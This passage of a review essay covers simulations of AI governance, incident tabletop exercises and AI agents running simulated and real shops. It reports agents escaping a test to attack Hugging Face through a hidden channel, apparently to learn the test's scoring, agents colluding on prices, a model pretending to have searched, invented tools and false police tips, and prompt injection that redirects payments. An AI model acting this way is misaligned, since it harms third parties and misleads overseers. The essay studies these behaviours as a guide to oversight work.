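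In the LLM-driven runs, moving from public to private benchmarks shrank the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (Clinical Reasoning, Legal Reasoning and Instruction Following).

Making Clinical Reasoning private raises its score because the program slightly changes a private benchmark's weights as well as hiding its tasks. It does this because public and private versions of a test rarely measure exactly the same things. Clinical Reasoning mostly tests knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65. Across all 13 benchmarks, however, reasoning has a weight of about 0.26 and knowledge only about 0.16, so developers put more effort into reasoning and their systems become better at it. The private version of Clinical Reasoning moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning.

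Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system rates 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning, and a clinical test measures only these two abilities. If the test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, the system scores 0.57. If the private version weights them equally, it scores 0.60. The score rises even though the system has not improved and the doctors who use it are no more satisfied. If the score already overstated their satisfaction, it now does so by more.

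Dave and colleagues checked the result in several ways:

- **Rules instead of language models.** The rule-based runs agreed with the LLM-driven runs on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. They disagreed on Adversarial Robustness, where both changes were small. The rule-based developers could not see which benchmarks were private, so the result is unlikely to depend on a language model's reasoning about secrecy. Both kinds of run used the same scoring code, however, so their agreement is no evidence that the scoring is realistic.
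- **Private benchmarks with unchanged weights.** In this null condition, the evaluator kept the tasks private but used the public weights. The gap on each benchmark then widened in 40% to 70% of seeds, which is roughly what chance would produce. The change in weights therefore explains the pattern, and secrecy alone does not.
- **Other language models.** The researchers replicated the result with Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, using three seeds each. The main LLM-driven runs had used Claude Sonnet 4.6.
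- **A calculation without the market.** Taking the systems' abilities at the end of a run and scoring them with both sets of weights gave the correct direction of change for all 13 benchmarks. With the abilities they had at the start, the same calculation was wrong for three.

The last of these checks separates what the simulation produced from what the modellers assumed. Over the 40 rounds, developers' investments made their systems uneven, and the pattern would have been different without that unevenness. But the modellers chose the size and direction of the weight changes. In the rule-based runs, these changes accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, while any shift in developers' investments caused by privacy accounted for very little.

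The gap on the same three benchmarks widened in all 10 LLM-driven seeds, but every seed used the same weight changes, so this agreement shows only that the random draws made little difference. Other modelling choices did affect the results. When the first set of benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs, although the gap for Instruction Following still did. When the researchers counted only the users who care most about safety, the gaps on four of the 13 benchmarks switched between shrinking and widening.

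The 10-to-3 split therefore doesn't show how many real benchmarks would improve if their owners made them private. The mechanism is more useful, because an evaluator could check whether a private test gives more credit than the public one to abilities that developers have already worked hard on. Dave and colleagues did not test any real benchmark for this. They write that the simulation "predicts no real market" and offer it as a source of hypotheses.

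A small comparison also covered evaluators that take fees from the developers they test. Market concentration moved in opposite directions depending on whether the developers were rule-based or LLM-driven. Because the two modes can disagree, their agreement on private benchmarks is a meaningful result.

### Oversight, insurance and combinations of policies

*Navigating Paradox in AI Governance* (Yamashita, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used an agent-based model to compare four styles of oversight for organisations that adopt AI. In the simulations, strict oversight kept compliance high but held back efficiency, while flexible oversight did the reverse. Market-driven oversight gave inconsistent results, and adaptive oversight balanced compliance and efficiency.

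The results for strict and flexible oversight follow almost directly from the meanings of those words. The result for adaptive oversight would be more informative if organisations could exploit it, for instance by behaving well only until the rules relax. If they cannot, a regulator that tightens rules when compliance falls and loosens them when efficiency falls will balance the two almost by definition.

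The insurance simulation by Yuan and colleagues, in which more firms adopted AI when they could insure against its failures, mixes assumption and interaction more closely. Qwen3-8B scores each possible adoption, and the program accepts the adoption only if the score is above a threshold. Insurance lowers this threshold in several ways. If half of a firm's neighbours use AI, the program counts them as 40% when insurance is unavailable and as closer to 50% when it is available, depending on how many neighbours are insured and how many claims insurers have recently paid. The option to insure also lowers the threshold slightly and directly. Panic raises the threshold, and insured losses cause less panic than uninsured ones.

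The modellers therefore wrote part of the increase in adoption into the rules. Interaction between firms adds to it, because each firm that adopts AI gives its neighbours more reason to do the same. Adoption was about 28 percentage points higher with insurance on average over the whole run, but only 9 points higher at the end. Insurance mostly led firms to adopt sooner, and many of them would have adopted without it.

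Yuan and colleagues varied the settings in 14 ways, such as higher premiums, worse losses and denser networks between firms. Insurance raised final adoption every time, by between 3.85 and 12.59 percentage points. But all 14 variations kept the rules that favor adoption in insured markets. Removing those rules one at a time would show how much of the increase depends on them.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced the language model's decisions with fixed rules while keeping insurance available. Final adoption was then 75.84%, with an average of 4.67 bankruptcies, close to the 74.97% and 4.33 in the LLM-driven market without insurance. Switching to fixed rules therefore had about as large an effect as removing insurance, partly because insurance covered only 41% of firms in the rule-based market, compared with 82% in the LLM-driven market with insurance. Yuan and colleagues did not report a rule-based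 market without insurance, so it is unclear how much insurance helps when managers follow those rules.

The low number of bankruptcies in the insured LLM-driven market also depends on three favourable assumptions, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge as limitations. Insurers pay valid claims before the program checks whether a firm is bankrupt, insured firms never become careless, and no fault in one vendor's AI system affects many of its customers at once. Such a fault could be especially damaging because insurers would face many large claims at the same time.

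Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used "simulation" in a different sense. They wanted to find promising combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had proposed 31 measures against political manipulation, and these can be combined in more than two billion ways.

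To judge a combination, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model aligned with ratings from members of the public then estimates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after the change. The researchers themselves rated what each measure would cost, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. The total score is

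F = α × M − β × C + γ × D

where M is the reduction in perceived harm, C the cost, D the public support, and α, β and γ the importance that the user of the method gives to each. Because nobody could score every combination, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

When cost, public support and harm reduction had equal weight, the search selected only a few cheap and popular measures. An example of such a measure is disclosure of AI use by news publishers, which had the lowest cost rating and strong public support. When harm reduction had the most weight, the search selected many measures of different kinds. Both results follow largely from the formula, because adding a measure lowers the score only slightly when cost has little weight.

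No agents interact in this method. It does not simulate developers looking for loopholes, firms copying one another, or regulators running out of money, so it cannot show whether a combination of policies would fail for any of these reasons. It also measures how much safer a story seems to readers, which may differ from how much safer the policy would make people. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and propose the method as a way to choose which policies deserve closer study. Agent-based simulation could be one way to study those policies, by testing how developers and users might respond to them.

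## How are AI incidents rehearsed, and does rehearsal improve the response?

Organisations rehearse AI incidents mainly through tabletop exercises. Some researchers have added LLM-driven agents, either as teammates for the players or as the crowd that responders have to manage. Exercises regularly uncover gaps in plans, and a few have led organisations to change their procedures. There is much less evidence that participants handle real emergencies better afterwards.

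### What responders have to do

The US government's guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), lists ten voluntary practices. Three agencies issued it: CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), the NSA (National Security Agency) and NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology). The guidance concerns "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

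The agencies define a control incident as one where AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the limits set by their operator. An agent that causes damage because an attacker planted instructions in its input does not count, since someone did instruct it. A control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target, because the AI system is the source and its target may belong to someone else.

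Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on a sealed network, and the agent gets out and breaks into another company's servers. The developer first has to notice the break-in. According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the agencies want developers to monitor several places, including the agent's reasoning, the software that runs it and its network traffic. The agencies also recommend tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent crosses a boundary, and logs that the agent can't alter.

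The next problem is attribution. The other company sees an intrusion that could have come from criminals, a foreign state or an AI agent. The developer has to trace it to particular agents and check whether similar agents did the same. Rerunning the test may not help, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov reports this difficulty from a NIST workshop in May 2026.

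Someone then needs the authority to stop the agent, even in the middle of the night and even if this ruins an expensive test. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to write down their response to defined scenarios in advance and have software carry it out automatically. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives an example of what happens without such a rule, in which a security analyst detects a stolen account but doesn't know who can approve disabling it.

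Containment means shutting the agent down, pausing similar agents, cancelling any passwords or keys it obtained, and closing any way back in that it left. Disconnecting one computer may not be enough, because an agent can often use many tools and online services.

The developer must also notify the other company and any firm whose systems the agent passed through. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing safety information, which is ongoing, from reporting an incident, which means formally notifying a government body. An exercise can easily confuse the two if a single player represents "the authorities".

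Recovery begins with rebuilding the system from clean copies. According to the National Law Review, the agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during model training, recovery must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

Delays at these stages add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue agent doubles the number of computers it controls every 20 minutes. If responders take a total time T to stop it, it will control

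N = 2^(T/20)

computers by then. With 40 minutes for detection, 60 for attribution, 40 for approval and 20 for the shutdown, T is 160 minutes and N is 256. If the developer has approved the shutdown in advance, T falls to 120 minutes and N to 64. Saving 40 minutes at any other stage would have the same effect, so an exercise should time every stage. Players who discuss the approval for as long as they like, with no clock running, will never see what the discussion costs.

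More than 400 people attended the May workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reports, and they discussed tabletop exercises on such failures. NIST plans to update its general incident response guide but has set no deadline. A single sentence in the October practices recommends drills and simulations, leaving developers to design them.

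### Exercises for officials and companies

CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that the first brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Virginia. They compared their response procedures and looked for better ways to share information. In the second, companies tried out a draft playbook for jointly handling AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

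The first exercise dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, the information on it, or other systems it runs or creates. That covers a hacker tampering with a company's chatbot, but doesn't obviously cover a company's own agent breaking into someone else's servers. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, includes failures without an attacker in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) and offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that goes wrong.

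RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises covers much larger crises. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people usually play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the president's senior security advisers.

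*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and have spread worldwide, taking over factories for no known reason.

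The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if an AI agent had launched the attack, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

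In every run, players wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted the government could. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and any shutdown would need the cooperation of manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case the attack had compromised their software.

These are good reasons to investigate shutdown and attribution. They show what the players thought they would need, but not whether any plan would work, since nobody tried to isolate a data centre or reach a manufacturer. The organisers also gave the players the answer to the attribution problem in the second turn.

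The mix of players varied widely between runs. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. In another run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts. Agreement between these groups suggests that a concern is common among people who know the field, but it is weaker evidence of what a real committee would decide.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Societal Warfare draws on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acting as the president's senior advisers. In the scenario, China uses online campaigns to exploit Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and these escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

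Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without a clear line to federal agencies. The report recommends faster attribution, agreement on who leads the response when a campaign crosses state borders, and written plans for managing incidents.

RAND also reports that players concluded hostile messages succeed because the public already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This is the players' opinion. It may be true, but the games can't test it because nobody in them tries to persuade members of the public.

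*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten further exercises, with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. That would be enough to study whether practice helps, but the series has other aims. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what information players look for, what capabilities they lack and what plans someone should write.

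### Software teammates

Tabletop exercises take up busy people's time, so most organisations hold few of them. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) replaces most of the participants with LLM-driven agents, which play the other members of the team. The exercise runs in a web browser and is based on Backdoors & Breaches, a card game in which defenders try to uncover the steps of a hidden cyberattack. An assistant offers hints, which become less frequent as the player gains confidence.

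Four graduate students tried the program, each playing alone, and said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. A short knowledge quiz could not show whether they had learned more, because the questions were so easy that nearly everyone did well. The pilot shows that such an exercise is feasible, but with only four players and no real incident, it does not show whether the exercise is effective training.

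Software makes it easy to rehearse an incident many times. If 1 in 20 versions of an incident includes a particular complication, such as an agent that has copied a password before the shutdown, a team that plays four randomly chosen versions has only a 19% chance of encountering that complication (1 − 0.95^4). After 100 versions, the chance is over 99%. An instructor can also replay the same incident with one difference, such as a warning that arrives an hour later, and compare the player's decisions.

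A simulated lawyer replies at once, and a simulated chief executive can approve a shutdown without losing any revenue. In a real incident, these people may be asleep, disagree or want to know what the shutdown will cost. Staff also have habits that aren't in any written plan, such as calling a trusted colleague before the official contact. A designer can program delays and refusals into the simulation, but has to guess what they would be.

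Human players don't guarantee realism either. A law student playing a cabinet member has no more experience of the job than a language model. People bring real authority and habits to an exercise only when they play their own jobs, as former officials did in some of RAND's runs. Software seems better suited to helping people practise individual skills between such exercises than to replacing the exercises.

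### A simulation that changed a university's procedures

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe working with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly five of its members, from May 2024 to August 2025. The study is one of the few to follow a simulation of LLM-driven people through to changes in real procedures, though it isn't about AI incidents.

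The researchers interviewed members of the team and then built five versions of the simulation:

| Version | LLM-driven agents | What it simulated | What the team did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students discussing a campus lockdown online | Doubted it, because nobody could check it against real conversations |
| 2 (April 2025) | 500 | Students at the graduation ceremony evacuating a simplified stadium after an official announcement | Listed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks and volunteers |
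| 3 (April 2025) | 3,000 | An evacuation of the actual stadium in severe weather, with volunteer coordinators | Used recordings to train the volunteers |
| 4 (June 2025) | Nearly 13,000 | The whole crowd, including families and friends | Accepted its picture of normal crowd movement |
| 5 (August 2025) | Nearly 13,000 | Different emergencies, announcements, exits and coordinator positions | Adopted two proposals and began a review of a third |

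In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote the agent's messages, while ordinary code moved the agents through the stadium and stopped them from colliding. An agent could learn of an emergency from an official announcement, the people around it or a group chat with its family.

The team cared about online rumours, the subject of the first version, but could not check that version because it had no access to private chats from past emergencies. Its interest changed once it could check a simulation by watching people leave the annual graduation ceremony. After seeing the third version, one member noticed that the crowd jammed well before reaching the exits, because students heading for distant exits collided on the way. This suggested placing volunteers further inside the stadium.

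In May 2025, the researchers watched the ceremony and recorded how the crowd left. More than half of the attendees were students' relatives or friends. Many students went to find them afterwards, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats. Volunteers had already trained with recordings of the third version, which included no families. The recordings may still have taught them something useful, but they left out the main cause of the worst congestion.

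The researchers added families and friends and increased the number of agents to match the real crowd. Three members of the emergency team then judged that the simulated crowd moved as they would expect on a normal graduation day. The published comparison shows a photograph of the ceremony beside an image from the simulation, and both show congestion in the same part of the stadium.

This is a fairly weak form of validation. The researchers had redesigned the simulation after watching the ceremony, so some of the resemblance comes from calibration. Predicting the crowd's movements at the following year's ceremony would have been a stronger test. The ceremony also ended without an emergency, and people fleeing a bomb threat may not behave like people looking for their parents after a graduation. Li and colleagues found that trust gained from the normal case carried over to the emergencies,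 although the team had less reason to trust the simulation there.

In the final version, the researchers measured how long 80% of the agents took to leave. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut that time by 23%, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The exit helped because it was close to the congestion between students and families, which the researchers had seen for themselves. It helped in severe weather and bomb threats, unless the threat was near that exit.

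The university didn't open the exit immediately because the proposal first needed a feasibility review. It adopted the other two proposals: to train coordinators to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The team noted that the police take charge in a bomb threat or shooting, which limits what it can change by itself.

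The study doesn't show whether the changed procedures would improve outcomes in an emergency. The team settled on them in the last month of the study, so the researchers had no chance to see them in use. A coordinator who shouts directions to a distant group might speed up its escape, or might send it towards a danger that neither of them can see. The study is good evidence that a simulation can help a team question its plans. Errors in the early versions were part of the reason it helped, because they prompted the staff to explain things they knew but had never written down.

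### Does practice carry over to a real emergency?

The most direct test of rehearsal would present a new incident to people who had rehearsed and to similar people who had not, then compare their responses. Hospitals have held disaster drills for decades, yet even there the evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) included only 21 studies in its review. Several suggested that drills help train staff, but most had serious design weaknesses.

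It is hard to tell from a real disaster whether an exercise improved the response, because nobody can replay the disaster without the exercise. Real disasters can at least show whether organisations acted on what an exercise had revealed. In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, about 300 officials and emergency workers in Louisiana rehearsed the response to Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that floods the city. The planners assumed that more than a million people would evacuate and that about 60,000 would die.

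Pam was a poor forecast of deaths, since Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. But it correctly predicted that the city would flood, that residents without cars would be stranded, and that demand for rescue, medical care and shelter would be huge. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the US House committee's report on the response to Katrina, concluded that governments had only partly applied Pam's lessons. A shortage of money had delayed follow-up work, and the plans were still incomplete when Katrina struck, though responders used parts of them.

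Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises led by the US Department of Health and Human Services, ran from January to August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spreads from China, infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. A draft report from that October found confusion about which agency was in charge, shortages of medical equipment, and inconsistent decisions about closing schools, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (New York Times, 2020).

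All three problems recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States confirmed its first case in January 2020, about three months after the draft report. Three months was long enough to settle who would be in charge, but probably not to build new factories for masks and ventilators. Pam's organisers had more time and still didn't finish their plans, so finding a problem early doesn't guarantee that anyone will fund a solution.

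Neither case shows that the exercises were useless. Without Pam, the response to Katrina might have been even worse. Both exercises are famous because governments performed badly in the disasters that followed, and few people remember rehearsals for emergencies that governments handled well.

Organisations can measure improvement without waiting for a disaster. FedScoop's article proposes that participants agree before an exercise on what would count as success, then record how long each decision took, whether containment worked and whether partners received evidence they could use. Someone should be responsible for correcting each failure, and the organisation should check that the correction works. If a team took 40 minutes to approve a shutdown in January and five minutes in a different scenario in June, it has improved in some respect. It might not be as quick with real revenue at stake,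 but the recorded times are better evidence of improvement than the participants' opinion of the exercise.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their behaviour seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

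The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

Earlier exercises covered some of this. The players in Robot Insurgency faced an attack of unknown origin that turned out to be the work of AI agents. They asked for ways to trace such agents and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. CISA's exercises brought AI companies together to practise sharing information. OpenAI took part in one, according to Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*.

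The published accounts of those exercises do not describe hundreds of agents coordinating through a hidden channel, or a developer that learns only after the victim has gone public that the attack came from its own test. In RAND's scenario, the president's advisers made the decisions, whereas in July the security staff of two companies had to make the first ones. RAND's agents were already beyond anyone's control. OpenAI could shut its agents down, but it first had to find out that they were responsible.

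The October practices address several of these gaps. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to restrict communication between agents and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although about half of the incidents disclosed since July affected someone else. He writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach, and that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but delays like these would leave victims to start the response alone.

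An exercise based on the July attack could begin at the company under attack, played by a team that sees only the company's own records. A second team would play the developer and see only what its agents had logged. The organisers would time how long the teams took to contact each other and stop the agents. In some runs, the intruder should turn out to be a criminal gang or a foreign state. Otherwise the players would learn to always blame the developer's agents and might overlook a human attacker in a real incident.

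## What can be learned from simulating the deployment of AI agents?

In the simulations described so far, a rule or a language model usually stands in for someone else, such as a regulator or a student leaving a stadium. A company that wants to know how its AI agent will behave after release can put the agent itself into the simulation. It then doesn't have to model how the agent makes decisions, because the simulation runs the same software that will be released. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation accurately represents the agent's users, the market, its tools, the other agents and the stakes.

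If an agent accepts a fraudulent offer in a simulated market, we know it can make this mistake. How often it will do so after release depends on how many fraudulent offers it receives and how convincing they are, and the modeller has to guess both.

### A market run by AI agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where AI agents do both the buying and the selling. A customer's agent might have to order crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, writes to the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. They also built a market for contractors.

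The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is twice the average price of the items, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. For a meal that costs $20 on average, V is $40. An agent that buys it for $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22 for its customer. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses $18.

Because the researchers created every menu and price, they could calculate the best possible total for all customers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that total when the program gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Results were worse when agents had to write their own searches, but the leading models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores its amenities.

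Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the researchers lengthened the list from three results to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. This doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good, but otherwise it rewards businesses for replying quickly rather than for offering a better meal. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this tendency explains part of the harm from longer lists, because an agent that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

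Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the buyers with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about their rivals' hygiene. Others used prompt injection, or placing instructions to an AI system in text that it reads. Prompt injection often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models to the manipulative business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the tactics.

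Developers could act on the prompt injection result even if they doubted everything else about the simulated market, since the same text could appear in a real restaurant's description. The advantage of replying first depends more on how the market works. For example, a real marketplace could hold the offers and deliver them together. The agents in the simulation also don't learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that loses orders to faster rivals never speeds up its replies.

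In a later simulation, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Rival companies in the United States generally can't legally agree on minimum prices, so a business that lets an AI agent set its prices has reason to monitor the agent's messages to competitors. Three agents with one another's email addresses may collude more easily than agents in a larger market, so the simulation is weak evidence of how common collusion would be.

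### A simulated shop and a real one

The best available comparison between a simulated and a real deployment also involves vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and instructs a second AI agent that fills the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

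The simulation uses an equation to model customers' purchases. GPT-4o estimates each product's usual price, usual sales and how strongly sales respond to price. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%, for example, a product priced 10% above normal sells about 20% less. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, day of the week and variety of products, and adds random variation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory over five runs, although its worst run ended at $476. One person who played for five hours finished with $844. A single player provides a weak comparison, and simple software can be harder to beat. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 simulated machines, four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a fixed rule for controlling inventory.

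Many of the failures in Vending-Bench started when the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date and told the second agent to restock. The restocking failed because the goods came later in the day. A person could have checked again, but the agents often treated the delay as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that its account was still being charged the $2 fee and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

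Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the idea in a real shop, partly to learn how the simulated research would carry over to the physical world. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Anthropic's employees were the customers and could message the agent. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesalers.

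By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of several AI and related companies. The machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but no agent made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shops |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the business | Agents assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't | An agent told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist |
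| Escalation after a setback | Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to refund an order that had in fact arrived | An agent described a delay in paying refunds as a nuclear apocalypse |
| Prices set too low | GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but charged too little | Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold metal cubes for less than they had cost |
| Giving in to customers | Could not occur, because customers couldn't speak | Agents gave away goods and discounts when customers pressed them |
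| Inventing things to satisfy a customer | Could not occur, for the same reason | One agent invented a purchasing tool, and another made up the names of four colleagues |

The simulation gave early warning of false beliefs, escalation and low prices. It missed a major cause of the real losses, customers asking for discounts, because it simulated customers with an equation. In one of the real shops, an agent agreed to sell $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he had just bought.

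This comparison can't measure how accurate the simulation was, because the models, instructions and tools differed. Anthropic's employees also enjoyed trying to trick the agent, probably more than customers of an ordinary shop would. A better test would run the same agent in both settings and publish a forecast from the simulation before the real shop opened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the trial, in which newer models ran the shop with better tools. The agent could see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to control the first. The chief executive approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model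 and shared many of its weaknesses, so the second was a weaker check than a different model or a person might have been.

Employees kept finding gaps. One persuaded both agents to consider a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law prohibits. The designer of a vending simulation would probably not include that law. Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far".

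Andon Labs used lessons from the real machines to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the new version includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Because these changes make the simulation resemble deployments that Andon Labs had already seen, new deployments test it more fairly. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 AI agents were also running shops and cafés. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the staff's suggestion that eggs would explode in the high-speed oven. A simulated kitchen could expose the mistake with the eggs only if its designer had specified what each appliance can cook.

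### Replaying real conversations

A developer can simulate a deployment using conversations from an earlier one instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method. The researchers take conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Another language model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

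This method simulates deployment but is hardly agent-based, since the user never responds to the new reply. Its main advantage is that the developer can check the forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. A standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But the replays did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor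 of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

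To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users' requests were the same as in deployment, and only the technical environment differed, such as the way tools responded. Most of the largest errors remained, so the simulated environment was their main source. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

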